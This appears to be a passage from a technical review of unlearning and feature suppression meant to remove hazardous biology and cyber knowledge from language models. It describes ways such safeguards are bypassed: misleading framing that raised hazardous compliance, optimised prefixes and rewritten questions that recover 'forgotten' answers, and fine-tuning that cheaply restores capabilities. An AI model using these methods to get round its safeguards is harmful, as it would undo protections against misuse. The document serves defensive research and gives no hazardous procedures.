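An attacker may also have to do things that a defender does not, such as avoiding detection or producing and spreading a pathogen. Suppressing the features for those steps could do little damage to a model's medical abilities, even if the model has to keep its knowledge of the underlying biology. This works less well in cybersecurity, where defenders often write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

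The counterargument is that the purpose of a request isn't always clear from the prompt. A programmer testing a patch and an attacker may both ask which input makes a program crash. If their prompts are identical, the model's activations and feature values are identical too, so no edit to the model, whether linear, nonlinear or gated, can treat the two users differently. This objection is weaker when prompts contain more information about what the user wants.

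A prompt can also misrepresent its purpose. One WildGuard prompt presents a request for a way to steal customers' payment details from an online shop as a security exercise. The edited Qwen model was vulnerable to a related trick, complying with 1.5% of hazardous requests in a direct test but 15.8% when a legitimate scientific example came first. The edit evidently responded partly to how a request looked.

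A feature for malicious purpose would be a poor target for suppression anyway, because it wouldn't contain the dangerous knowledge. Suppressing it might stop the model from recognising an attack and refusing to help. It would be more useful for triggering a gate, which again amounts to an input filter. Features can plausibly separate out knowledge that only attackers need, but when attackers and defenders need the same facts, a developer has to choose between removing those facts from the model and controlling who can ask for them.

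*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model but trains the model to mark it internally and refuse questions about it, partly because an unlearned model's wrong answers may still contain usable hazardous information. It reports that these refusals spread to related harmless questions much less than refusals from ordinary refusal training do. However, anyone who downloads the model also gets the hazardous knowledge, because it is still in the weights.

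## Whether the knowledge is removed or only silenced

A model can fail a virology test because it no longer contains the knowledge, or because it still contains the knowledge but doesn't express it. In the second case, the knowledge might return after a small change to the model, and might still influence untested behaviour. Most results so far are based only on models' answers, which aren't enough to tell the two cases apart.

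### Defining the difference

A capability is silenced if someone can restore it without teaching the model the information again, for example by switching off a clamp. It is removed if the model would need as much help to relearn it as a model that never had it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level in between, where the model's internal representation of the subject is weaker but not gone.

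By this definition, a run-time clamp can only silence the knowledge, because it leaves the weights unchanged. That still leaves the question of whether the rest of the model can use the knowledge while the clamp is on. A weight edit could either remove the knowledge or only silence it.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can encode knowledge that its output doesn't reveal at all. The last step of a language model turns the final activation R into token scores, WR + b, and then turns the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. If moving R along some direction v adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities don't change, so nothing the model encodes along v can show in its output.

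Their theorem allows the amounts added to differ from a common value by up to ε. Let S be the answer that the model is supposed to have forgotten, and μ_S the average position of R along v when the answer is S. Then, under some assumptions about noise,

information about S in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

information about S in R ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

where N measures how widely the positions μ_S are spread and τ² is the variance of the noise along v. If N is 15 times τ², the activation holds at least two bits, enough to pick one of four options. The output reveals none of this if ε is zero. The theorem shows that such hiding is possible, but not that any particular unlearning method causes it.

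### Why wrong answers and failed probes settle little

A wrong answer may mean only that an intervention has added misleading information. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* that many unlearning methods add false or irrelevant information instead of removing what was there. Farrell and colleagues' clamp seems to do this, since it made the model almost certain of one particular wrong answer about bats.

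Uncertainty isn't proof of removal either, because developers can train a model to be uncertain. Sun and colleagues' own method trains a model to assign equal probability to every answer option in automatically generated questions. Unlearning can also damage only the last steps of the computation. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that small changes near a model's output can distort its test scores while leaving its internal features intact.

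Researchers therefore also use probes, small separate models trained to predict something from another model's activations. Li and colleagues used linear probes on models unlearned with RMU and found little sign of the hazardous knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a more demanding probe, which writes out an answer from the activations at a given layer. On the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks, these probes recovered substantial information from models that seemed to have forgotten it, including models on which linear probes had failed.

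In one example, a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model had unlearned a set of news articles. When asked what year a party took place, the model output 2004, but a probe on an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005. One correct year could be luck, and a probe trained on part of the forget set might learn some of the answers from that training. Training the same kind of probe on a model that had never seen the articles would be a useful control.

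Probes can also miss knowledge because they read only the activations that a prompt produces. If RMU scrambles the activations at an early layer, the model may never retrieve facts stored in the weights of later layers. A probe would then find nothing, although the facts are still in the model.

Recovering correct answers from an unlearned model may not show that it kept the knowledge if the test itself can supply the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* examines an attack that searches for a 100-token prefix that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Such a prefix can carry about 1,500 bits, and the correct answers it produced on WMDP-Bio amount to about 1,430 bits, so in principle the prefix could have contained the answers.

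To test this possibility, the paper optimised a prefix on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that had memorised the test. The same prefix raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had not unlearned anything, from 39.9% to 53.8%. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain the original attack's results. That attack optimised its prefix on fewer than ten questions and used no copy that had memorised the rest, so it is unclear where the other answers could have come from if not from a model.

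### Looking for a model that never knew

The best evidence of removal would be an unlearned model whose internals and behavior are indistinguishable from those of a model that never had the knowledge. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, point out that training such a model for comparison is usually too expensive. O'Brien and colleagues did train models on filtered data, but only at 6.9 billion parameters, and a developer would need a new comparison model for every subject and every model being unlearned.

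Peleg and colleagues instead use TOFU's fictional authors. No model can have learned about them before training on TOFU, whereas most large models have already learned about Harry Potter. For each question, they take the model's activation and subtract its activation on a version without identifying names. They expected these differences to point in similar directions when the model has learned about the subject and to scatter when it hasn't. This held in all ten models they tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

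Part of the contrast may come from the choice of subjects. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while TOFU has only 20 questions per author, so a sample of 100 must cover at least five unrelated authors. The differences might scatter even if the model knew all of these authors well.

Peleg and colleagues then applied the measure to about 45 unlearned models. Models with more scattered differences tended to recover less knowledge when given examples in the prompt, a moderate rank correlation of −0.51. The direction of the relationship depended on the type of attack, however, so a scattered pattern doesn't by itself show that knowledge is gone.

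Ren and colleagues describe a more direct comparison, using three groups of invented authors from the same source. A model learned about two of the groups, then unlearned one of them, and never saw the third. If it had really forgotten the unlearned authors, its activations on them should have resembled those on the never-seen authors. Instead, its activations on the retained and never-seen authors stayed close together, while those on the unlearned authors formed a distant cluster. The model evidently still recognised the authors it was supposed to have forgotten. Methods that appeared to unlearn better also tended to separate the unlearned authors more from the other groups.

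### The French feature in Gemma 3

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tests whether knowledge has only been silenced by measuring several uses of it. The researchers suppressed one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature specific to French in Google's Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French but still understood it and kept its MMLU performance. They conclude that SAE interventions change what a model tends to say but leave its knowledge in place.

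An earlier paper, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reached a different conclusion from similar experiments. Suppressing the two features most specific to a language raised loss much more on text in that language than on other text. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing several French features together had a larger effect on French than their separate effects would suggest, with no such extra effect on other languages. The paper interprets this as the loss of a specific language capability.

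The two results are compatible. Loss on French text measures how well a model predicts the next French word, so it would rise even if the model still understood French but had become unlikely to write it. The Gemma 3 study's separate comprehension test can distinguish a lost capability from a suppressed tendency, which the earlier paper's measure can't do.

It is less clear whether the result carries over to hazardous knowledge. A multilingual model can express the same content in many languages, so it has to choose one. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) traces this choice through the layers of several models, including Gemma 3, and finds that they settle the output language before the content. A French feature may therefore act as a switch for the output language. Knowledge of how a virus replicates probably has no comparable switch, because the model can't explain replication without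 using that knowledge.

The features also differ. The French feature evidently promotes French output. The biology features that Farrell and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues suppressed in gemma-2-2b-it were in an early layer, where features have little direct effect on the next word. Suppressing them might impair the model's understanding of a question more than its ability to write an answer. WMDP also tests whether a model can recognise the right option, which is closer to understanding than to writing, so a clamp that lowers WMDP accuracy to chance has disrupted something that the French intervention left intact.

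PISCES is a closer match, since it suppressed written answers but did poorly on multiple-choice questions.

The French study is therefore weak evidence about what happens to virology knowledge, but good evidence that one kind of test isn't enough. A model with silenced French could still read a French document and act on it. Similarly, a model with silenced virology might fail to explain a procedure but still choose the correct next step in a longer task. A comparable experiment on hazardous biology would check whether a model that can't answer a question can still spot an error in someone else's answer or summarise a technical passage correctly.

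### What RMU leaves behind

In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) reported an early sign that unlearning leaves much of the targeted knowledge in place. They compared the original Zephyr-7B with a version unlearned with RMU, which behaved roughly as if a large random vector had been added to its activations on hazardous prompts. When they counteracted this disturbance, the model wrote coherently again and recovered about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP-Bio and about 45% of the accuracy it had lost on the cybersecurity questions. Given Li and colleagues' scores for Zephyr-7B, that would put its biology accuracy at about 54%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning and 31.2% after.

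The model learned nothing new about biology in this experiment, so most of the lost accuracy on biology reflected silenced knowledge. The remaining loss is harder to interpret. In one case, the original model had correctly named a well-known drug-resistance mutation in flu, but the repaired model wrote a fluent answer denying that the mutation existed. Arditi and Chughtai suggest that RMU had repurposed parts of the network that used to help with the subject, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive. The correction may also have removed only part of the disturbance.

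One of RMU's developers replied that their paper mainly considered models that users access through a company's servers. The developer was unsure whether to call the method unlearning or robust refusal. The same doubt applies to DSG, because its clamp disrupts the model's processing of flagged inputs much as RMU does.

### A network small enough to inspect

In a large model, nobody knows exactly where the knowledge is, which makes partial recovery difficult to explain. Samanta and colleagues avoided this problem with the small network that they also used to study the geometric limit on separating overlapping directions. An encoder compresses 16 features into four numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the features. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs. The decoder's output for feature B is

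max(0, u_B · h + b_B)

where h is the list of four numbers, u_B is a set of weights, and b_B is a bias, a constant added to the result. Feature A, which the network should keep, has exactly the opposite direction to B.

Samanta and colleagues kept the encoder fixed throughout. They first trained the decoder to rebuild all 16 features, then trained it to stop reporting B. They measured how well B could still be detected from the output using AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher score than one without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. After suppression, the average over 100 networks was 0.505, so B seemed to be gone.

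They then restored a single number, the bias b_B, to its value before suppression, and AUROC rose to 0.815. The decoder had still been computing a useful score for B, but the lower bias had pushed the score below zero, where the output discards it. With a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the output still detected only 35.5% of the inputs containing B. Some of this loss was unavoidable because A and B cancel each other when both are present.

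Samanta and colleagues also tried ignoring the sign of the score instead of restoring the bias. B's output became active again, but its AUROC was 0.159, far below chance, because it now responded more strongly to A than to B. A stronger response alone is therefore poor evidence of recovery, and a recovery test has to include inputs that lack the suppressed feature.

An output close to zero can also keep almost all its information. In a version of the network with a smoother output function, suppression cut the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but AUROC only fell from 0.853 to 0.851. The equivalent in a language model would be a correct answer that has become very unlikely but still ranks above the wrong ones.

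### When the signal does fade

Because the encoder was frozen, suppression changed only how the decoder used the four numbers, so B's signal was certain to remain in them. Samanta and colleagues therefore repeated the suppression step while training the encoder as well. The table compares the two versions, each averaged over 30 networks.

| | Encoder frozen | Encoder trained too |
|---|---|---|
| Length of B's direction | 0.2000 | 0.0023 |
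| AUROC of B's output, bias restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| AUROC of a linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| AUROC of a more flexible probe | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Same, with a little noise added | 0.915 | 0.502 |

Restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe found almost no trace of B. But a more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still detected B well above chance. Anyone using only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone. Noise at 10% of the typical activation size was enough to hide the remaining trace. This matches the survey's middle level, at which knowledge is weaker but not gone.

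The main reason for the fading was the training of the other 15 outputs. If B is independent of the other features, it can only interfere with their reconstruction. Under simplifying assumptions, the error on those outputs is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where v is B's direction, σ² is the variance of B's strength, n is the number of features, and H measures how much each direction disturbs the other outputs. Any part of v that disturbs them raises the error, so training shrinks it. Parts that don't disturb them can remain.

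Another comparison supports this explanation. Training only the other outputs, with B still present in some inputs, shrank B's direction from 0.2000 to 0.0025. When B was absent from every input, its direction didn't change.

If something similar happens in language models, dual-use knowledge would be harder to remove. Virology is useful for predicting medical text, so training a model to keep its medical knowledge would tend to preserve some of its virology too. Training on retained text unrelated to virology might leave that knowledge unchanged. Samanta and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't establish that large models behave this way, since their networks are tiny and B is independent of everything else by design. Restoring the bias also required a saved copy of its old value, so the method can diagnose suppression but isn't a practical attack.

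### What this implies for clamps and weight edits

A clamp resembles the frozen encoder. The layers before the clamp are unchanged, so any knowledge of the subject they contain is still there. Later layers receive an altered activation, but the clamp doesn't change the features that the researchers didn't choose or the SAE's reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressed behaviour could return while the features stayed clamped, mostly through the reconstruction error.

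Weight edits are more likely to remove knowledge, depending on what they change. An edit near the output may do little more than the suppressed bias did. CRISP trains the model to stop activating the chosen features at several layers, so it could weaken the internal signal as well as the answer. However, its training measures success through the SAE's features, and nothing in that training pushes the model to remove hazardous knowledge from the reconstruction error.

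Ren and colleagues argue that LoRA, the form of fine-tuning that CRISP uses, can't truly erase knowledge because it leaves the original weights frozen. This is right only while LoRA's changes are kept separate from those weights. Once a developer merges them, experiments are needed to determine whether the knowledge survives.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose training directly against internal traces. Their method, PARS, trains probes to extract the forgotten information from several layers while training the model to defeat them. On TOFU, a measure of how much the model reveals over 64 sampled answers fell by 82.7%. But a model that defeats one family of probes may not defeat a stronger one, as the decision trees showed in the small network. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses SAEs to check whether researchers can restore supposedly forgotten features in image classifiers, which avoids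 retraining a model for comparison. The most demanding test for a weight edit is whether further training brings the capability back unusually quickly.

### Whether silencing is enough for a hosted model

A company that runs a model on its own servers might argue that it doesn't matter whether the knowledge is removed or only silenced, because its users see only text and can't restore a bias, read an activation or switch off a clamp. Ren and colleagues accept much of this argument. They say suppression may be sufficient in practice if the model doesn't reproduce the knowledge under the expected conditions of use.

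Suppression can fail when a prompt differs from those where the model is expected to use the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* says that suppression holds against people who can only send prompts, but only under standard conditions, which attackers don't keep to. Ren and colleagues describe a TOFU experiment in which an unlearned model invented an answer to a full question but answered correctly when given only part of it. In another study they cite, automatically optimised prompts recovered 54% of the knowledge that models had supposedly forgotten. These experiments used fine-tuned models, but a gated clamp has the same problem whenever its gate misses a prompt.

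If a capability has been removed, no prompt will bring it out, so the company doesn't have to anticipate every wording. If it is only silenced, safety depends on how thoroughly the company has tested the ways users can reach the model. Those tests should include long tasks in which the model might use the knowledge without stating it. Silencing is also harder to justify if customers can fine-tune the model, since they can then change its weights.

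Still, the reply is largely right for an ordinary chatbot. The company running it can watch for attempts to get around the suppression, add input filters and fix failures as they appear. It only has to prove that users can't readily get at the knowledge, not that the knowledge is gone. But it must protect the weights as carefully as if the model had never unlearned anything, because anyone who steals the weights of a model protected only by a run-time clamp gets the hazardous knowledge intact.

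## Whether further training brings the capability back

A relearning test checks whether further training restores a capability that developers tried to remove. A model can learn virology from virology papers even if it never knew any, so recovery alone doesn't prove that the unlearning failed. The test therefore needs a reference model that was never trained on the forget set. If the unlearned model learns the material faster than the reference model under the same training, it probably still had some of the knowledge, whereas if both learn at the same rate, it probably had to learn the material anew.

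### Comparing recovery with a model that never knew

TOFU's fictional authors make a reference model easy to produce. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B on all 200 authors and made copies of it unlearn 20 of them. They trained the reference model only on the other 180. Then they trained every model on questions about all 200 and tracked how much each could reproduce about the 20.

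Their measure, extraction strength, depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest exactly. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model needs the first 15, the extraction strength is 0.25. The table shows the average after different numbers of passes through the training data. FRP, a method developed by Chen and colleagues, sets selected weights to zero.

| Passes | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
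|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Before the extra training, the RMU model appeared to retain even less of the knowledge than the reference. After one pass, it reproduced more than the reference did after ten, so RMU had evidently left most of the knowledge in place. FRP's effect lasted much longer, but the model still ended at twice the reference's score. None of the three methods therefore completely removed the knowledge about the authors.

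For hazardous knowledge, a reference model is usually too expensive. In 2024, Deeb and Roger introduced a cheaper design that keeps the extra training from teaching the model the answers to the test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers divide the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible, make the model unlearn both, then train it on one and test it on the other. One of Deeb and Roger's datasets contains twentieth-century events and their dates. A model that learns when one event happened learns almost nothing about when another did, so if training on some dates brings back others, the model probably still had them.

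In Deeb and Roger's experiments (2024), accuracy on the held-out facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on newer work at Anthropic. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) cite Deeb and Roger's study and one by Łucki and colleagues (2024) as showing that jailbreaks or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore a lost capability at negligible cost.

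Chen and colleagues got a similar result without using any of the forget set. RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 44.6% to 27.0%. Training for one pass through the retain set raised it to 42.4%. The original model scored 43.0% after the same training, so RMU's effect had almost disappeared.

Recovery may be this rapid because unlearning tends to block a route that many facts share, leaving the facts themselves intact. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) cites earlier research for this explanation and reports results that fit it. It measured how accessible the forgotten knowledge still was inside each unlearned model, then trained the models further. Models with more accessible knowledge needed fewer steps to recover it (rank correlation −0.70) and regained somewhat more of it (correlation 0.35). But the measure was almost useless for predicting which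 individual facts would return, which is roughly what one would expect if training reopens a shared route.

### When nothing comes back

If no model recovers the capability in a relearning test, the test may have been too weak. Chen and colleagues varied the training data, the length of training, the size of each update and the training algorithm. Some settings left every model almost unchanged, and others damaged all of them so badly that they could hardly relearn anything. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded settings in which no model recovered appreciably, leaving eight that could reveal differences between the unlearning methods.

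Whether unlearning appears to survive further training can depend on the data used. When Chen and colleagues used RMU to make Llama-3.2-3B forget 20 authors, its extraction strength fell to 0.034. One pass of training on the retain set raised it only to 0.058, and one pass on the forget set raised it only to 0.075, but training on both sets together raised it to 0.810.

A model may also show little recovery because it lost little of the capability in the first place. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which lowered its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%. After one pass of training on the retain set, accuracy fell further, to 53.5%. Judged by recovery alone, the noise still did better than every real unlearning method in the comparison that left the model usable.

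*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same pattern across four models: further training recovered almost nothing when unlearning had changed almost nothing. Recovery was less predictable in badly damaged models. Three of them, all versions of Llama-3.1-8B, regained at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. A Zephyr model unlearned with RMU started near chance and regained 27.8 points. Low recovery is therefore good evidence of lasting unlearning only if the model had clearly forgotten the subject, still worked well otherwise, and went through training that restored the subject in other unlearned models.

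### A high recovery rate without further training

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, report recovery rates of up to 84.3% for unlearned models after changing only the questions, with no further training. They used four fine-tuning methods, including RMU and NPO, to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget two of the fictional authors in TOFU. Another language model then rewrote the 40 questions about those authors in eight styles, such as role-play and multiple choice, and revised the attempts that failed.

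An automatic judge scored how much of the true answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. Recovery rates for the four unlearning methods ranged from 72.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. By this measure, unlearning achieved very little, even though several of the methods did very well on TOFU's standard test of forgetting.

However, the judge was fairly lenient, and when the researchers checked ten responses by hand, they agreed with its verdict on seven. Multiple-choice questions can also hint at their answers, so even a model with no knowledge of the authors might sometimes pass the 0.2 threshold. Comparing that model's pass rate with the 84.3% would show how much of the 84.3% reflects remembered facts. Simply asking the questions in seven other languages produced a measured leakage of only 2.95%.

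For a hosted chatbot, this kind of test matters more than a relearning test, but it is less useful for predicting what someone with the model's weights could do.

### Fine-tuning a model with the clamp in place

Most relearning research concerns changes to the weights. Muhamed and colleagues also tested DSG, a run-time clamp that suppresses features when a gate flags the input as hazardous. They considered a company that lets customers fine-tune gemma-2-2b-it through its servers without giving them the weights. The company can apply the clamp during fine-tuning, afterward, or both.

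Their test trained the model on the WMDP-Bio questions for ten passes. The table describes how six versions scored on WMDP-Bio over that time.

| Version | Accuracy over the ten passes |
|---|---|
| Original model, no clamp | Fell at first, then rose |
| RMU, no clamp | Rose quickly and ended above the original model |
| Original model, clamp applied afterwards | Protected at first, then rose gradually |
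| Original model, clamp active during training | Near chance for about six passes, then rose gradually |
| Original model, clamp active during training and afterwards | Near chance through the seventh pass |
| RMU, clamp applied afterwards | Near chance throughout |

Muhamed and colleagues think the clamp resists fine-tuning because the model's activations are stable. Fine-tuning changed the directions of the activations very little, so features chosen beforehand could still detect biology questions and disrupt the model's answers. They suggest that keeping the clamp on during training stops the model from reactivating its old knowledge, so it has to develop new ways of answering. As evidence, they point out that training loss with the clamp on was much higher on WMDP-Bio than on MMLU.

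The higher loss is weak support, because the clamp disrupts the model on flagged questions whatever kind of learning is taking place. The early scores are also hard to interpret. The existence of a separate combined version implies that one version had the clamp on during training but not during the test. That version had never unlearned anything, yet its accuracy dropped to chance almost immediately. Training may have adapted it to clamped activations and left it unable to answer normally. Even the original model lost accuracy at first, which Muhamed and colleagues attribute to training temporarily undoing its ability to follow instructions. Some of the apparent protection may therefore be damage to the model. Consistent with this, the versions trained with the clamp on lost a moderate amount of MMLU accuracy in later passes.

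Another problem is that the models trained on the test questions, so even a model that knew no biology could raise its score by memorising the answers. The experiment therefore shows that the clamp slows learning of the answers and that RMU doesn't. It can't show how much of the rise in RMU's score was old knowledge returning, because it had no reference model or held-out questions.

The protection also depends on the company keeping the clamp in place, so it doesn't help once the weights are public. When the company hosts the model, it receives the customer's training data and could reject a file full of questions about pathogens. The clamp would therefore be most useful against data that passes such a check but still restores hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues' result with the retain set shows that such data can exist for fine-tuning methods.

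### Making the changes harder to reverse

Two papers from 2026 propose explanations for why further training undoes unlearning so easily, along with edits meant to last longer. Neither method uses an SAE, but both are relevant to how developers should use one.

Xiao and colleagues used principal component analysis to study which directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set are changed by unlearning. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the activations vary along them. The first few, the dominant components, account for most of the variation and capture what many texts have in common. The rest, the minor components, capture more of what is specific to each text. Ordinary unlearning mainly changed activations along the dominant components, and further training often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less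 of the change along minor components.

Their theory approximates the share of the change that training reverses along component k as

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that component, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Suppose that training reverses 90% of the change along one component. Along another with a hundredth of the variance, the same training would reverse only about 2%. By this formula, a hundred times as much training would still reverse 90% there too. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited training couldn't reliably restore minor components, because the updates for different texts tend to cancel out. Both arguments rely on a linear approximation of how the network learns.

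Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that changing those components does little to reduce the loss. They combined it with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking trains the output of each feed-forward block to be orthogonal to its original output, and CIR removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on held-out questions before and after training on the rest of the forget set.

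| Method | WMDP-Bio, unlearned | WMDP-Bio, retrained | WMDP-Cyber, unlearned | WMDP-Cyber, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The original model scored 64.0% on biology and 57.6% on cybersecurity. After retraining, RMU had lost about 90% of its effect on cybersecurity and 62% on biology. The best combination performed strongly for a method that changes only the weights, keeping biology near chance and lowering MMLU accuracy only from 65.1% to 64.5%.

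Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding it to MLP Breaking lowered the biology score after retraining by 29 points, and then adding MCU lowered it by another three. Adding MCU to RMU alone made almost no difference on either WMDP subject.

Xiao and colleagues also report the gap between the scores before and after further training, which overstates MCU's benefit. On cybersecurity, MCU shrank the gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that reduction came from a higher starting score. Without MCU, the unlearned model started at 20.2%, below chance, so it may still have recognised some right answers and avoided them.

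A control experiment supports the idea that dominant components matter. Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of components from the loss each time, either the dominant ones, ones from the middle of the order or random directions. After retraining, the cybersecurity scores were 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively. The biology scores differed by only about three points. The details of the method also mattered a good deal there. A version that didn't treat the average activation as a separate component scored 35.4% after retraining, worse than leaving MCU out.

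Chen and colleagues look at weights instead of activations. Let W_ij be the weight that connects input j of a layer to output i, and let x_j(F) and x_j(R) be the typical sizes of that input on the forget set and the retain set. They define the weight's importance for each set as

forget importance = |W_ij| · x_j(F) / x_j(R)

retain importance = |W_ij| · x_j(R) / x_j(F)

with a tiny constant added to each denominator to avoid division by zero. The idea is that training can change a weight only when its input is active. If an input is almost always zero on the retain set, training on that set will barely move the weight, so an edit there should survive. This argument weakens when the training data also includes the forget set, because those texts make the input active again.

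Their score for an edit, the forget-retain alignment gap, is how well the squared weight changes match the first kind of importance, minus how well they match the second. Both matches are cosines, so the score depends on where the changes are, not on their overall size. Across 24 unlearned models, none of which used Chen and colleagues' own method, higher scores went with less recovery later (rank correlation −0.74). The total distance the weights had moved had a correlation of only −0.10 with recovery.

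FRP applies the same principle by zeroing feed-forward weights, usually 3% of them, that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. When Chen and colleagues compared models that had kept similar amounts of other knowledge, FRP models recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less of the removed capability than RMU models. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, FRP lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, and accuracy was 41.7% after further training on the retain set. With RMU, the same training raised accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2%.

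FRP's durability came with a 12-point drop in Qwen's MMLU accuracy, from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it by less than one point. FRP also left cybersecurity accuracy far above chance. The extra training used only the retain set, where the argument about inactive inputs works best. On TOFU, where the training included the forget set, FRP slowed recovery but didn't prevent it.

### What this suggests for weight edits based on SAEs

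Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included CRISP, SSPU or PISCES in their comparisons, so their results apply only indirectly to weight edits that use an SAE. The two explanations also suggest different conclusions.

Targeting features looks promising if Chen and colleagues' account is right. CRISP suppresses features that are active on hazardous text and rarely on harmless text, a criterion close to the one FRP applies to weights. But CRISP's fine-tuning can change any weight in the layers it edits, so its updates may be spread out even if the features are specific. PISCES changes only vectors that strongly contain a chosen feature, so its edits are probably more concentrated.

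Xiao and colleagues' account is less encouraging. As Zehavi and colleagues argued, SAE training favours whatever explains the most variation in activations. The features it learns may therefore lie mostly along the dominant components, where further training reverses changes most easily. Knowledge in the SAE's reconstruction error, which CRISP's suppression loss doesn't target, may lie along the minor components.

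To test CRISP convincingly, researchers would need to divide the virology texts into two parts, train the edited model on one, and question it about the other. They would also need to give a model edited with RMU the same training, to confirm that this training can restore a capability.

### Keeping the capability from forming

Developers can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by never letting the model learn it, most simply by filtering hazardous documents out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this in 2025, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The British government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, describes filtering as more than ten times as effective against such fine-tuning as defences added after training.

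These filtered models are also the closest reference for hazardous biology, and they show the most that unlearning could be expected to achieve. Co-author Stephen Casper overstated their resistance to further training when he said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". According to Maiwald and colleagues, restoring the lost performance took up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, but someone could do this for less than $100. Their estimate assumes that suitable training data is already available, which may not be true, and that the person can fine-tune a language model.

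Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models in October 2026. These models learn by predicting hidden parts of amino acid sequences, much as a language model learns from text. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They measured how well each model predicted hidden amino acids, the effects of mutations, and which distant parts of a protein touch.

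Larger models were better at predicting the effects of mutations, but filtering reduced this gain mainly on viral proteins. Filtered models gained 36% as much from the increase in size as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins. In the largest model, about three-quarters of the loss in predicting viral sequences came from one family, the retroviruses. Retroviruses were also the only family with a clear decline in predicting mutation effects.

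Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive case cost $47 to $79 in computing time. The fine-tuning used at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the 315 billion used in the original training. It slightly worsened the medium-large model's predictions for non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than the gain for viral proteins.

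UK AISI's summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), describes filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that filtered models may already contain some dual-use information, which a simple linear probe can extract. A model can evidently infer part of a missing subject from related material.

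Filtering fails here for a different reason than RMU does. Further training, sometimes on harmless text, can bring back knowledge that an RMU model never lost. A filtered model has to learn the knowledge from new data, and in the protein experiments the researchers supplied exactly the data they had removed. Filtering therefore protects much better when the relevant material is hard to find than when anyone can download it. Editing the features or weights of an existing model is unlikely to do better in that case.

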